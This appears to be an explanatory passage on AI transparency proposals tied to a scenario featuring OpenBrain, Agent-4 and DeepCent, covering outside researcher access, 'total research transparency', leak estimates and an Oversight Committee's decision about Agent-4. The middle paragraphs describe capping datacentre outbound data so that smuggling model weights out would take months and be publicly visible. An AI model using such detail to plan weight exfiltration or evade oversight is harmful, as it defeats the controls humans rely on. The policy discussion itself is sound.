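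Kokotajlo called for more openness in April 2025. He wanted chief executives to declare that building human-level AI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Companies would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, and employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. Under these rules OpenBrain could hardly have kept Agent-4 to itself. The rules would also give far more people a chance to misuse or steal it, a risk he accepts but thinks companies and officials will exaggerate.

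The most ambitious transparency proposal is in *AI 2040*, the project's plan for a verified slowdown. *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends "total research transparency", under which the public could see nearly all code, experiments and training runs at the leading companies. The weights and some of the training data would stay secret.

To protect the weights, research datacentres could limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, with a public copy of everything that leaves. Agent-3's weights take up about ten terabytes, so smuggling them out would take up the whole limit for almost four months, and the transfer would appear in the public copy.

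The plan compares total transparency with two more closed systems. In the first, researchers and auditors work inside a secure area and release edited reports. In the second, they can't leave or communicate with anyone outside. The rough estimates are that 67% of algorithmic advances would leak under total transparency, 47% with edited reports and 14% under full isolation. The plan accepts the 67% figure on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. Officials who can consult only the companies' own experts are likely to regulate badly, because those experts have a conflict of interest. The Oversight Committee has the same problem when it decides about Agent-4, and the company's leaders also vote on that decision.

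Total transparency would also reduce the reward for racing, because a company that discovered a faster but less readable way for AIs to think would immediately have to share it with its competitors. This works only if all the leading projects take part, including China's. If only OpenBrain opened its research in October 2027, DeepCent could copy the algorithms and might soon close its two-month gap. The committee could still have published its members' names, its votes and the rules it gave the AI, because none of these would have helped DeepCent build anything.
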